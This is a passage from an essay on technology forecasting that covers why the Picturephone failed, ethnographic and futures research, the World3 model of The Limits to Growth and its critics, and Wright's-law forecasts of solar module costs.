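In *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), Noll concluded that a picture added little to a telephone call and, for some users, made it worse. He argued that neither price nor technology had much to do with the Picturephone's failure. He used to poll lecture audiences informally. Some people raised a hand when he asked who would like to see the person they were calling, but very few did when he asked who would like to be seen, a distinction AT&T had not made. A number of people raised a hand when he asked who would pay extra *not* to have video.

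Newspapers had raised the same objection before anyone could buy a set. *Reinventing Television and Family Life, 1960-1990* (Spaulding, 2018) collects columns from 1964 onwards about women who answer the Picturephone straight from the shower and families who have to keep the house tidy in case it rings. These predictions were about homes, but according to Spaulding, AT&T never offered the service for home use. Invention & Technology says customers could have had a set at home, though few households would have paid $160 a month. The sets that failed were in offices, where people were already dressed. The columnist Ruth Millett observed in September 1964 that people on the telephone let their minds wander, write shopping lists and paint their nails. Her observation is more useful because office workers do much the same, and a camera would show them doing it.

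In *Picturephone and the information age*, the historian Lipartito (2003) asks instead why so many capable people were convinced that the device had to come. As Spaulding summarises him, Bell's engineers believed that pictures would naturally follow voice, and saw the Picturephone as the start of a single network for speech, video, text and data. The 1970 model could already display information from a computer. In Lipartito's view, calling the device a failed telephone misses its purpose, because the engineers were working towards the kind of network that people later used every day. This explains the overconfidence well, but a forecaster could not use it to estimate how many sets AT&T would rent by 1975, which was not Lipartito's aim.

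The economic explanation, which Big Think gives briefly, is that the service was expensive, and it was useless unless the people you called had it too. Thirty sets can form 435 different pairs and 100,000 sets about 5 billion, but most of those pairs are worthless because nobody wants to call everyone. Suppose a manager has 40 business contacts, and seeing each one when they talk is worth $8 a month to her. If a fraction *s* of them have sets, a set of her own is worth 40 × 8 × *s*, or 320*s* dollars a month. At $160 a month, she will rent one only if at least half of her contacts already have one. At half that price, a quarter would be enough. Customers like her would keep their sets if everyone had one, but none of them would want to rent the first.

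Noll's explanation implies that the $8 was really zero or less. In that case, no discount and no number of other subscribers would have made the Picturephone worth renting.

Evidence from the time gives some support to the economists. Seven weeks after the launch, a Philadelphia newspaper ran a story about a subscriber who had only 17 people to call. After a sales campaign and a 50 percent discount in Chicago, AT&T placed more than five times as many sets there as in Pittsburgh, while Chicago's metropolitan area had about three times the population. The campaign may have mattered as much as the discount, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of price. A firm could have made up for the lack of other subscribers by equipping its own managers, but few firms rented more than a handful of sets, which counts against the economists. Without long-distance service, though, firms could only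 have connected offices in the same city.

### What an anthropologist would have done

Ethnography is the anthropologist's main method. The researcher spends weeks or months among the people she studies, watches what they do, asks them about it, and tries to learn which distinctions matter to them. A survey can measure how many people hold an opinion, but someone must first think to ask about it. A new product has no sales curve, and an existing product's curve shows only what people bought under the conditions they were offered.

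A small sample can reveal a behavior worth studying even when it is too small to measure how common that behavior is. If one telephone user in five regularly does something else during calls, the chance that ten users picked at random include at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The same ten people would give a very poor estimate of the proportion. An ethnographer in Pittsburgh in 1969 might have noticed people pacing, reading their mail or pulling faces at a colleague while they talked, and could then have asked for a survey of how common that was. After the Picturephone had failed, InContext Design, a consultancy that sells this kind of research, similarly argued that telephones had come to let people move around while they talked, but the videophone fixed them in front of a screen again.

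Genevieve Bell, the best-known anthropologist in the computer industry, joined the chipmaker Intel in 1998. In the early 2000s she visited about 100 households in seven countries in Asia and the Pacific to see how people lived with phones and computers. Intel's field researchers also found that many Chinese parents feared a home computer would distract their children from schoolwork, so the company designed one with a physical lock that limited children to their lessons. Intel thus used the research, but to show that the research predicted demand, one would have to compare the machine's sales with those of an ordinary computer and with what Intel's marketing staff had expected.

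Bell's essay with the computer scientist Paul Dourish, "Yesterday's Tomorrows" (2007), is more relevant to forecasting. It is about ubiquitous computing, the idea of building computers into everyday surroundings, which the engineer Mark Weiser set out in 1991. Bell and Dourish found that nearly half of the papers at the field's main conference between 2001 and 2005 still placed ubiquitous computing in the near future. They argued that it had already arrived, in a form the researchers did not recognise. Drivers in Singapore paid road tolls automatically through a unit in the car, and South Koreans in dense apartment blocks had fast internet connections and used their phones for almost everything. Government policy and housing had shaped both cases, and neither looked like the seamless laboratory version.

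The essay is sound but limited evidence. Readers could check its claims about Singapore and South Korea at the time, unlike the claims in most corporate success stories. However, Bell and Dourish chose two countries that suited their argument, and they described the present, so they made no forecast that could have proved wrong. Forecasters can still learn from the essay to look for places where people already use something close to the predicted technology, as they did in AT&T's own booths.

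Tricia Wang, an ethnographer, did fieldwork in China for Nokia, then the world's largest maker of mobile phones. She lived among migrant workers, sold dumplings on the street and spent nights in internet cafés. In 2009 she told the company that even people on low incomes would soon want smartphones and make large sacrifices to buy them. By her account, Nokia's managers replied that she had about a hundred informants while they had millions of data points, which showed no sign of such a trend. Within a few years Nokia's phone business had collapsed, and in 2013 the company agreed to sell it to Microsoft.

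She was right about Chinese demand, and the reply she describes was poor, because data on people who buy cheap phones don't show what they would do if smartphones became affordable. Still, this is weak evidence for ethnography as a forecasting method. The account is her own, given after the outcome was known, and she has not published a dated report with a figure that anyone could score. Apple had already been selling the iPhone for two years when she made her prediction. Nokia also lost its customers in Europe, where nobody needed fieldwork to learn that people wanted smartphones, and most histories of the company blame its software and slow management. Nokia misjudged its main market even though it employed ethnographers and could learn from their fieldwork. Jan Chipchase, a well-known field researcher at the company, studied, among other things, how people in poor countries shared phones,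 and Nokia sold a cheap model with separate address books for people who shared one.

A fair test would collect forecasts from ethnographers and from market analysts for several dozen products before launch, including some that later flopped, and then compare the forecasts with sales. No company seems to have published such a test.

### Ethnographic Futures Research

Some anthropologists have studied the future directly. Starting in the late 1970s, Robert Textor of Stanford University adapted the ethnographic interview to create Ethnographic Futures Research. The interviewer picks a date, often about 25 years ahead, and asks someone to describe the future of their own society in three scenarios. For the first two, the person imagines a hundred possible futures ranked from worst to best, then describes roughly the ninetieth and the tenth. Choosing these positions excludes utopias and apocalypses.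 The third scenario is the future they think most probable. The interviewer asks neutral questions, checks for contradictions and reads back a summary, which the person corrects until it is right.

Textor wanted each person's full view of the future, including the values by which they judged one future better than another, whereas RAND's Delphi panels moved towards a median. He used his method in Thailand, and in Austria for a study of how microelectronics would affect society by 2005.

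The accuracy of the interview method is unknown. Textor presented the interviews as a way of learning what people hope for, fear and expect, which they may then act on, and he did not claim that the most probable scenario would come true. The Austrian study's target date passed more than twenty years ago, so its scenarios could be compared with what happened, but nobody seems to have done this. For now, the method is better suited to deciding which futures people want than to estimating what will happen.

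### Video calling after all

AT&T tried again in 1992 with a colour videophone that used an ordinary telephone line and cost $1,500. Noll predicted in the New York Times that it would fail because "consumer psychology" had not changed, and *The Videophone 2500* (NYU Poly Archives) confirms that it failed. *Theorizing failure in digital media. Four eclectic theses* (Magaudda and Balbi, 2024) recounts how mobile operators promoted video calls on their new third-generation networks in the early 2000s, again with little success. After 2000, Invention & Technology concluded that most people do not want to see, or be seen by, the person they are talking to.

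Video calls later became very common. Skype added video in 2006, Apple released FaceTime in 2010, and during the 2020 pandemic millions of people used Zoom for meetings, lessons and family parties. This suggests that the wish not to be seen was not a fixed fact of psychology.

The economic explanation accounts for the reversal better. By 2020 most people in rich countries already owned a laptop or phone with a camera, so an extra video call cost almost nothing and nearly everyone they knew could answer it. In the example above, the price had fallen to zero and *s* was close to one. The explanation fits the failure of video calls on third-generation phones less well, because many of those phones had cameras. However, operators usually charged extra for video, and both callers needed a suitable phone. Even a forecaster with the right model would have struggled to predict the date. Young quotes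 a historian and a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who both attribute the final jump to a sudden crisis among people who already had the equipment.

The social explanation had some predictive value. Columnists warned of a problem in 1964, and Noll's 1992 forecast was public, specific and correct. But neither the columnists nor Noll gave a condition under which people would change their minds, so anyone who relied on them would have been right for about forty years and then badly wrong. Magaudda and Balbi warn against this habit of treating a failure as inevitable. Millett's point has held up better than the general claim about psychology, since people in long meetings often switch their cameras off, presumably to do the sort of thing she described.

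In *Prospects for video telephony*, Kraut and Fish (1995) made the best forecast of how people would use video. They thought Noll had exaggerated, and reviewed field trials in which people kept using video phones after the novelty had worn off. They expected costs and technical barriers to keep falling and routine social calls to be the main use at home.

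## The Limits to Growth and its social-science critics

In 1970 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began writing its assumptions about the whole world from 1900 to 2100 as equations, whereas AT&T's engineers had left most of their assumptions about customers unwritten. The Club of Rome, a private association of industrialists, officials and scientists, sponsored the work. Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at MIT, had built a first world model for the Club that summer and soon expanded it into World2. His former student Dennis Meadows then directed the team that built World3.

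In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) presented the results to the public. They wrote that if present trends continued, growth would end within a hundred years, most probably in a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity. The book sold about ten million copies.

### How World3 works

World3 tracks stocks, which are quantities that fill and drain like water in a bath. The main ones are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, nonrenewable resources and pollution. The computer repeats one calculation for each of them:

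new stock = old stock + (inflow − outflow) × length of the time step

Births add to population and deaths reduce it, while investment adds to capital and wear reduces it. Resources have no inflow. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) counts about 150 equations in the model, of which 33 describe stocks and flows. Most of the rest, with more than 400 constants, describe how one quantity influences another, such as how food per person affects the death rate.

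These influences form feedback loops. In a positive loop, growth causes more growth, as when factories make the machines for new factories. A negative loop holds growth back, as when a larger population has less food per person and more people die. Many negative loops act only after a delay. A pollutant may take 20 years to harm anyone's health, and families may take a generation or two to respond to higher incomes by having fewer children. Because of these delays, population and industry can grow past the level the Earth can support before the negative loops stop them.

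In the standard run, Meadows and his team assumed that society would keep working as it had since 1900, and that resources would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Industry grows and uses up the best ores. Mining then takes a larger share of capital, leaving less for new factories, until investment no longer replaces worn-out machines. As industry shrinks, farms lose their fertiliser and hospitals lose their equipment. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, and then hunger and poor health care drive up the death rate.

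The team then tried to rescue the simulated world with better technology.

| Change to the model | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None (standard run) | Scarce resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new material to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Lack of food |
| The same, with farm yields also doubled | Pollution |
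| The same, with perfect birth control as well | Scarce resources, pollution and lack of food together |

The Limits to Growth assumes that each of these improvements happens once, while the growth it has to offset continues every year. Much of the later dispute was about this assumption.

Meadows and his team said none of the runs was a prediction. They considered each run valid only until collapse begins, because they could not imagine how people would behave after that. But they also wrote that without major change, growth would "certainly" stop within a century, and most readers took the book as a forecast.

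### A fixed stock and a growing one

Suppose that a stock would last *s* years at today's rate of use, and that use grows by a fraction *r* each year. Meadows and colleagues calculated its lifetime as

T = ln(*rs* + 1) / *r*

Known reserves of chromium would last 420 years at a constant rate of use, but 95 years if use grew by 2.6 percent a year. At that growth rate, five times as much chromium would last only 154 years.

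Now suppose that prospectors and engineers also enlarge the remaining usable stock by a fraction *g* each year. The lifetime becomes

T = ln(1 + (*r* − *g*)*s*) / (*r* − *g*)

or simply *s* if the two rates are equal. The table shows a stock that would last 100 years at today's rate of use, when use grows by 3 percent a year.

| Yearly growth of the usable stock | Years until it runs out |
|---|---|
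| 0 percent | 46 |
| 1 percent | 55 |
| 2 percent | 69 |
| 3 percent | 100 |
| 4 percent | Never |

At 4 percent, there is always another hundred years' supply. That cannot continue forever on a finite planet, but it may for a long time. Covering the 130 years from 1970 to 2100 would take about 16 times the original stock. Whether people could find that much depends on the material and on how much of it mining companies have already counted. Companies count as reserves only the ore they have found and can extract at a profit.

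*The Limits to Growth* listed 308 million tons of known copper reserves, which would last 21 years with growing demand, or 48 years if reserves were five times as large. Miners have since extracted more than 308 million tons, and known reserves are now about three times as large as in 1970. Demand grew about half as fast as the 4.6 percent a year in the book's table.

The team knew that reserves can grow and that prices matter, but they did not put prices into World3. In a separate model that included rising costs and substitutes, chromium lasted 125 years, and doubling the reserves added only 20 more.

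### The Sussex critique

The Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex was the first outside group to obtain the technical documentation. Its critique appeared in 1973 as *Models of Doom*, edited by the physicist Sam Cole, the economist Christopher Freeman, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and the innovation researcher Keith Pavitt. The book included a reply from the modellers.

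The Sussex researchers varied the model's constants and found that those for capital and resources affected the outcome far more than the others. *Malthus in, Malthus out?* (Julien and Freeman, 1974) argued that the constants for capital were poorly supported. In World3, industrial capital lasts 14 years on average, and three dollars of it produce one dollar of output a year, although the economist Simon Kuznets had found capital-to-output ratios between two and eight. The model divides investment among industry, services and farming according to a pattern from 58 non-communist countries in 1968. When Meadows tried a capital lifetime of 21 years, the simulated world collapsed in 1970. He took this as a sign that 14 was about right, but it could equally mean that something else in the model was wrong.

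The group also tried steady improvements in usable resources and pollution control instead of one-time ones. This postponed the collapse indefinitely, for the same reason as in the last row of the copper-style example above. Cassen and Cointe (2022) report in *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* that the economist William Nordhaus tested Forrester's World2 and also found that small changes in the rate of technological change could prevent collapse.

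These tests show that the conclusion depended on an assumption about technology, but they do not show that technology will keep improving fast enough. The critics' optimism has held up better for metals than for pollution. Many countries have sharply reduced lead and sulphur in the air, but annual global carbon dioxide emissions have more than doubled since 1972.

In a weaker test, the group found that the model could not be run backwards to reproduce the past. Turner (2014) reasonably considers this irrelevant to whether it runs properly forwards. A cup of coffee cools to room temperature whatever temperature it starts at, so a good model of cooling can predict its temperature in an hour. But if we worked backwards from that later temperature, a tiny error in measuring it would give a wildly wrong estimate of how hot the coffee was at the start.

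### Politics in the equations

The Sussex group also argued that the equations contained political assumptions. They found it hard to explain why the modellers had allowed so little adaptation "except in terms of their prior [political] commitments". Jahoda wrote that the model needed an extra variable, "man". Nordhaus made a similar complaint about World2, in which he saw a population of "insentient beings" who could neither limit their families nor invent substitutes for scarce materials. (Critics of existential risk research have since objected to value assumptions in that field too.)

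Some of these assumptions are easy to find. World3 treats the world as a single region with average food per person, so famine in the model can result only from too little food overall, never from poor people being unable to afford it. Other assumptions are in details that few readers would check. American Scientist points out that a modeller can combine the effects of health services, nutrition, pollution and crowding on life expectancy by adding or by multiplying them. If health services fell to zero, adding would only remove their contribution, while multiplying would reduce life expectancy to zero. Meadows and his team multiplied, but kept the result between 20 and 80 years.

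It is harder to show that political commitments caused these choices. The modellers stated openly that they had assumed income distribution and attitudes to family size would follow past patterns. They also knew some of the social research. They described how new seeds and fertilisers in Mexico had raised harvests while the average landless labourer's working year fell from 194 days to 100, and they regretted that their model could not show such effects. One of the 17 team members worked on social and political trends. The team discussed most of this knowledge only in the text and left it out of the equations.

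The assumptions still had political consequences. Forrester told a congressional committee that slowing investment in industry and food production would help slow population growth. Much of the harm from that policy would have fallen on people in poor countries. In 1976 a group at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina published a model that began from these people's needs. As Cassen and Cointe describe it, the group assumed that the world could meet everyone's basic needs within environmental limits, and used the model to work out how. The group concluded that this could be done with more equal distribution and less wasteful consumption, but that it would be much harder for poor countries without technological progress. The Argentine group stated its political aims more openly than the MIT team, but its optimistic conclusion also depended heavily on its assumptions.

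### Boyd's test

Robert Boyd, an ecologist, had shown the same dependence more simply in "World Dynamics: A Note", which *Science* published in 1972. He rewrote Forrester's World2 as a technological optimist might. He added technology as a new stock, let it reduce the pressure from resources, pollution and food, and changed the equation for births so that rising living standards would lower them. The collapse disappeared, and the simulated population settled at a high standard of living without the restrictions Forrester had recommended.

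Boyd showed that optimists and pessimists could each put their beliefs into the model and get them back as results, so the model could not settle their argument. To show this, he only needed to change the assumption that the two sides disagreed about, which required no new data or help from a sociologist. He did not claim that his version was more realistic.

### The modellers' reply

The modellers rejected the charge that they had left technology out. In their "Response to Sussex", which Cassen and Cointe quote, they said they had built it into each relationship after sorting technologies into three groups:

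- technologies that were feasible and that institutions already used
- technologies that were feasible but not yet in institutional use
- technologies that were not yet feasible

*The Limits to Growth* left out the last group to avoid basing society's future on inventions "whose side effects we cannot assess". It also argued that faith in technology distracts people from the real problem of growth in a finite system.

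This is a reasonable rule for planning, because a government should not count on an invention that may never come. As a rule for forecasting, however, it leads to pessimism, because it assumes that no one will invent anything important for over a century. Popper was right that nobody can describe a future discovery in full, but a forecaster in 1972 could still expect miners to keep finding cheaper methods, as they had for a long time.

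The modellers answered that scarcity raises prices and people respond to them, so a model can leave out prices and connect scarcity directly to the response. Julien and Freeman replied that price changes have psychological effects of their own, which often amplify the original change in supply. The shortcut is sound only if the modellers estimated the response correctly, including how fast people find substitutes.

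Donella Meadows, the book's lead author, later conceded part of the criticism. In a passage that EncycloReader reproduces, she expressed fairly high confidence in the model's feedback loops but called some of its numbers "pure guesses". She listed the constant ratio of capital to output, which the Sussex group had also attacked, as the first of her doubtful assumptions.

### What fifty years of data can show

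By the 1990s some critics were saying that the collapse predicted in *The Limits to Growth* had not happened. Purvis, in an overview of the book's reception also titled *The Limits to Growth*, notes that this did not refute the book, because its standard run continues smoothly into the early 21st century. However, the book's simple extrapolation of population gave about 7 billion people for 2000, nearly a billion too many.

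Graham Turner compared the original runs with data in 2008 and again in 2012, and both times the standard run fitted best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the exercise with a 2005 version of World3 and four scenarios:

- the standard run
- a run with twice the resources
- a run with very rapid technological progress
- a run in which people deliberately stabilise population and industry

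She compared them with data on population, births, deaths, food, industrial output, services, resources, pollution, human welfare and humanity's ecological footprint.

Her master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), written under an earlier name, uses three measures of fit. The first is the percentage gap between model and data in the latest year, and the second is the gap between their rates of change. The third, the normalised root mean square difference, covers the whole period. To calculate it, one squares the gap for each year, averages the squares, takes the square root and divides by the average of the data.

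Herrington found that the runs with doubled resources and with rapid technological progress fitted the data best and the stabilised world fitted worst, though the differences were often small. In both of the best-fitting runs, growth stops within a decade or so of 2020. Pollution then causes a collapse in the run with doubled resources, while rapid technological progress leads to a milder decline.

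News reports often presented this as confirmation that collapse was coming. But a run with strong technological progress, the factor the Sussex critics had stressed, fitted about as well as a run that ends in collapse. The scenarios separate mainly after 2020, so earlier data barely distinguish them. If someone thinks collapse and mild decline are equally likely, and the data are 1.2 times as probable under the collapse scenario, the probability of collapse rises from 50 to only about 55 percent (1.2 ÷ 2.2).

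*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel 2023), the most recent of these studies, goes further and adjusts the model's constants to match historical data. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, though most peaks are higher and come a few years later. One of the largest changes was to the lifetime of industrial capital, a number the Sussex group had questioned. The continued collapse answers the complaint that the result depended on badly chosen constants in the standard run, but not Boyd's objection to what the equations leave out, because the study keeps the same equations.

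The standard run is only now being properly tested. According to Resilience, its world industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and its population in the mid-2030s. Actual industrial output was still growing in 2025. A few more years of growth would not refute the modellers, who said the exact timing was not meaningful, but growth in both output and population until 2050 would be hard to reconcile with the standard run. A fall in output would prove them right only if it came from scarce resources or pollution rather than, say, a war.

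### Ascher on core assumptions

A single disputed model cannot show whether assumptions usually matter more than methods. In *Forecasting*, the political scientist Ascher (1978) compared about fifty years of expert forecasts of American population, economic growth, energy use, transport and technology with what happened. Elaborate methods did not reliably beat simple ones. Accuracy depended mainly on what he called core assumptions, the forecaster's basic beliefs about the conditions in which a trend would develop. Recent forecasts were generally more accurate than older ones, largely because their assumptions were more up to date. He called the habit of keeping an assumption after the facts have changed "assumption drag".

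Population is one of his clearest cases. In the 1930s and 1940s American demographers expected low birth rates to continue, so they missed the baby boom. A better method would not have corrected the error, because it lay in that assumption. The United States had about 132 million people in 1940, after a decade of growth at about 0.7 percent a year. Compounding that rate gives 169 million for 1975, only 5 million more than adding the same number of people every year. The actual population was about 216 million, 47 million above the compounded figure, which required growth of 1.4 percent a year.

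Ascher's evidence is about forecasts of national trends, many of them for only five to twenty years ahead, so it may not fully apply to forecasts of a century of world history. It also does not compare single-discipline teams with mixed ones. It does directly support checking assumptions. A forecaster should list the few that matter most, ask when anyone last tested them, and rerun the forecast with alternatives. Boyd did roughly this without help from the social sciences.

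Another discipline becomes useful when a forecaster must decide which alternative to believe. Before *The Limits to Growth* appeared, the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse had found in *Scarcity and Growth* (1963) that the cost of extracting most minerals in the United States fell between 1870 and 1957, even as the country used far more of them. Meadows and colleagues instead cited rising prices for mercury and lead. An economic historian on the team could have told them that these two metals were unusual, and that a model in which declining ore quality soon outweighs improvements in mining needed a strong argument for why the fall in costs would reverse. Adding a social scientist would not have been enough to predict the baby boom, because the demographers who missed it were already social scientists.

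## Solar power costs and the case for statistics alone

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price of a watt of solar generating capacity at $256 in 1956. By the end of 2025 it was about nine cents, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026*. *The Limits to Growth* and its critics had disagreed about how fast technology would improve, and neither side had a tested way to estimate it. Forecasters of solar prices now have a tested method that needs only past costs and production, and so far its forecasts have mostly been more accurate than those of both experts and large models of the energy system.

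### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that planes became cheaper to build as manufacturers built more of them. Wright's law generalises this to other products. Cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = *a* × *x*^(−*w*)

Here *x* is cumulative production, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *w* determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). If cost falls by 20 percent per doubling, 2^(−*w*) is 0.8 and *w* is about 0.32. After ten doublings, cumulative production is 1,024 times as large, and the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of what it was.

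Moore's law instead relates progress to time. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Researchers now also apply the term to any technology whose cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, however many units manufacturers make.

When production grows steadily, the two laws give the same cost forecast. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 7 percent a year, and nobody can tell from the record which law is correct. The forecasts differ when growth changes. If production levelled off, each doubling would take longer than the last, so under Wright's law the cost would fall more and more slowly. Under Moore's law it would still fall by 7 percent a year. This matters to a government considering subsidies for solar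 panels, because buying panels today makes later ones cheaper only if something like Wright's law is true.

### Tests on past technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws by hindcasting. They picked a past year, fitted a curve to the data up to that year, forecast the later years and compared the forecast with what happened. They repeated this for 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer memory, with records spanning 10 to 39 years. Of the six formulas they tried, Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. They dropped one formula that combined the two laws because it forecast so badly, although it fitted past data well. The choice among the remaining formulas mattered little, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

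Wright's law had some advantage in this test because the researchers used the true figures for later production. Anyone using the law to predict the cost in a given year has to predict production as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) also used the true production figures for 51 products.

Farmer and Lafond studied how quickly forecasts get worse as they look further ahead. They assumed that each year's change in the logarithm of cost is a steady trend plus a random shock, and that the shocks add up. The expected squared error *h* years ahead is then

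*K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The term *h* comes from future shocks and *h*²/*m* from misjudging the trend. With five years of data, the squared error is 10*K*² at five years ahead and 100*K*² at twenty, so the typical error is about three times as large. With 33 years of data, the twenty-year figure drops to about 32*K*².

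They checked this with almost 6,400 hindcasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicted, but squared errors were about twice the predicted size, which they attributed to a tendency for good years to follow good years. They adjusted the formula for this and applied it to finished solar panels, called modules. Modules cost 82 cents a watt in 2013, and their cost had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980.

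Extending that trend gives a price of about 25 cents for 2025, in 2013 dollars. The actual price was nine cents, or about seven in 2013 dollars. Under the adjusted formula, a price that low had only about a 6 percent chance. The forecast was right that the price would keep falling steeply, but it greatly underestimated how far.

Experts did worse than simple models in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), in which Meng, Way and colleagues tested expert surveys and four models against actual costs in 2019. CMCC's summary of the study, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, reports that the models' central forecasts were closer for five of six energy technologies. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the true cost much more often, because experts tended to be overconfident. Both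 approaches underestimated progress in five of the six technologies. The researchers warned against generalising from six related technologies over at most ten years.

### What the energy models assumed

Governments also rely on large models that simulate energy and the economy together. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected nine modelling teams' 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6 percent a year and were all below 6 percent, but costs actually fell by 15 percent a year.

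| Yearly fall in cost | Share of the 2010 cost left in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 2.6 percent (average projection) | 77 percent |
| 6 percent (above every projection) | 54 percent |
| 15 percent (actual) | 20 percent |

Modellers call these figures projections rather than predictions because they depend on assumptions about policy. But policy can't explain much of the gap, since Way and colleagues found the same pessimism in scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies. Many of the models included Wright's law, but their builders had added minimum costs for solar power and limits on how quickly it could be installed, because without them the simulated world switched to solar implausibly fast. Actual costs then fell below several of the minimums. According to Way and colleagues, a forecast published in 2010 using Wright's law alone came far closer to the 2020 cost than any of these projections.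 This fits Ascher's finding that core assumptions matter more than methods, since the modellers' added assumptions made forecasts from Wright's law less accurate.

*Clean technology cost projections*, a data paper from 2025, notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too high. Even the extrapolation in pv magazine's *Empirical approach shows PV is getting cheaper than all the forecasters expect* (2023) was too cautious. It extended the trend from 22 cents a watt in mid-2023 to 9.7 cents in 2030, but the price was already below 9.7 cents by the end of 2025. Over the longer run, the curve has been stable. According to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*, ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's technology roadmap, calculates a fall of 26 percent per doubling for 1976 to 2025, compared with 25.8 percent in the previous edition.

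Some of the recent drop has little to do with learning, however. World solar capacity grew from about 1.24 terawatts at the end of 2022 to 2.95 at the end of 2025, or about 1.25 doublings. With a 26 percent drop per doubling, a price of 22 cents should have fallen to about 15 cents. Much of the further fall to nine cents happened because Chinese manufacturers made more modules than developers could install and cut prices to sell them, as PV Tech's *The PV Review, 2025* describes. Wright's law is about costs, but the solar record consists mostly of prices, which can diverge from costs for years.

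Extrapolating trends in solar use has gone much worse. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing at its past rate, it could supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of final energy use. Farmer and Lafond had cautioned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. They compared their extrapolation with an expert-based scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels supplied 16 percent of electricity in 2050. That share now looks far too low. Forecasters often model the spread of a technology with S-curves, in which growth starts fast and levels off, but *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting them.

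### Why solar modules suit the method

The price data for solar modules are unusually good. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) gives prices from 1975 to 2024 in inflation-adjusted dollars per watt. A watt of capacity is the same today as it was in 1975, whereas televisions have changed greatly. Forecasters also had only one number to predict, and buyers cared about it a great deal. Trend lines for AI ability are much shorter, and researchers dispute what they measure.

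The method is less reliable when the forecast covers more than the module. Nagy and colleagues predicted that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12. They predicted about two-thirds of that, or 4 cents, for large plants, which was reasonable given the actual world average of about 5.7 cents. But many American households paid much more than 12 cents, because permit, sales and installation costs fell more slowly than module prices. Farmer and Lafond noted that installation cost about half as much per watt in Germany as in the United States. Studying local permit offices and installers could have improved a forecast of American household solar costs, but it would have added little to a forecast of module prices.

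### Firms that planned by Moore's law

Sociologists have a different explanation for why such curves hold. Donald MacKenzie argued that a pattern of technical progress can persist partly because engineers and managers expect it to and invest accordingly. He suggested that Moore's law could show how such patterns form. Mollick (2006) follows this up in a history of the law, and describes how foreign competition helped to establish it as a fact in the industry. Moore himself came to think that his law had almost driven the semiconductor industry "rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in Bits&Chips, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

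An example shows how a forecast could do this. Suppose a company must spend $500 million to have a new chip-making machine ready in two years, and earns $50 million on each one it sells. It needs ten orders to break even.

- If chipmakers read a forecast that the next generation of chips will arrive in two years, they fear falling behind and order 20 machines. The company makes a profit of $500 million, and the chips arrive in two years.
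- If the forecast is three years, only two chipmakers order early. The company would lose $400 million, so it waits, and the chips arrive in three years.
- If the forecast is six months, it fails, because nobody can build the machine that quickly.

The two-year and three-year forecasts are both self-fulfilling, and we cannot tell from engineering alone which will come true. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* likewise describes chip progress as a social process within material limits.

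MacKenzie's argument explains why Moore's law was so regular, but it would not have improved most forecasts made with it. Someone who had seen a new generation of chips every two years would have correctly predicted the next one in two more years without knowing why. The explanation should be most useful for predicting when the pattern will break, since a forecaster could watch whether firms still believe in the schedule and can afford to keep it. The record is discouraging even there. The industry stopped publishing its international roadmap only after Intel said in 2015 that its own interval had stretched to about two and a half years, and engineers had already been warning for years about physical limits and the cost of factories.

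Shared expectations cannot explain all such trends either. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies include polystyrene, Japanese beer and American milk, whose costs also fell fairly steadily, and brewers and dairy farmers are unlikely to have been trying to keep up with a famous prediction. The solar industry's roadmap, ITRPV, first appeared in 2010, after prices had been falling for more than three decades.

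### German and Chinese policy

Historians can point out that the number of solar panels doubled partly because of government policy. In 2000 the German parliament guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, several times the market price of electricity. Germans bought panels in large numbers, and Chinese firms built factories to supply them, often with cheap loans and help from local governments. When European governments cut their subsidies, the Chinese government created a large market at home. The policy scholar Gregory Nemet tells this history in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019).

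German legislators also forecast that solar panels would get cheaper, so they set the guaranteed payment for new panels to fall by 5 percent a year from 2002. By paying people to buy panels, the law helped bring the price down.

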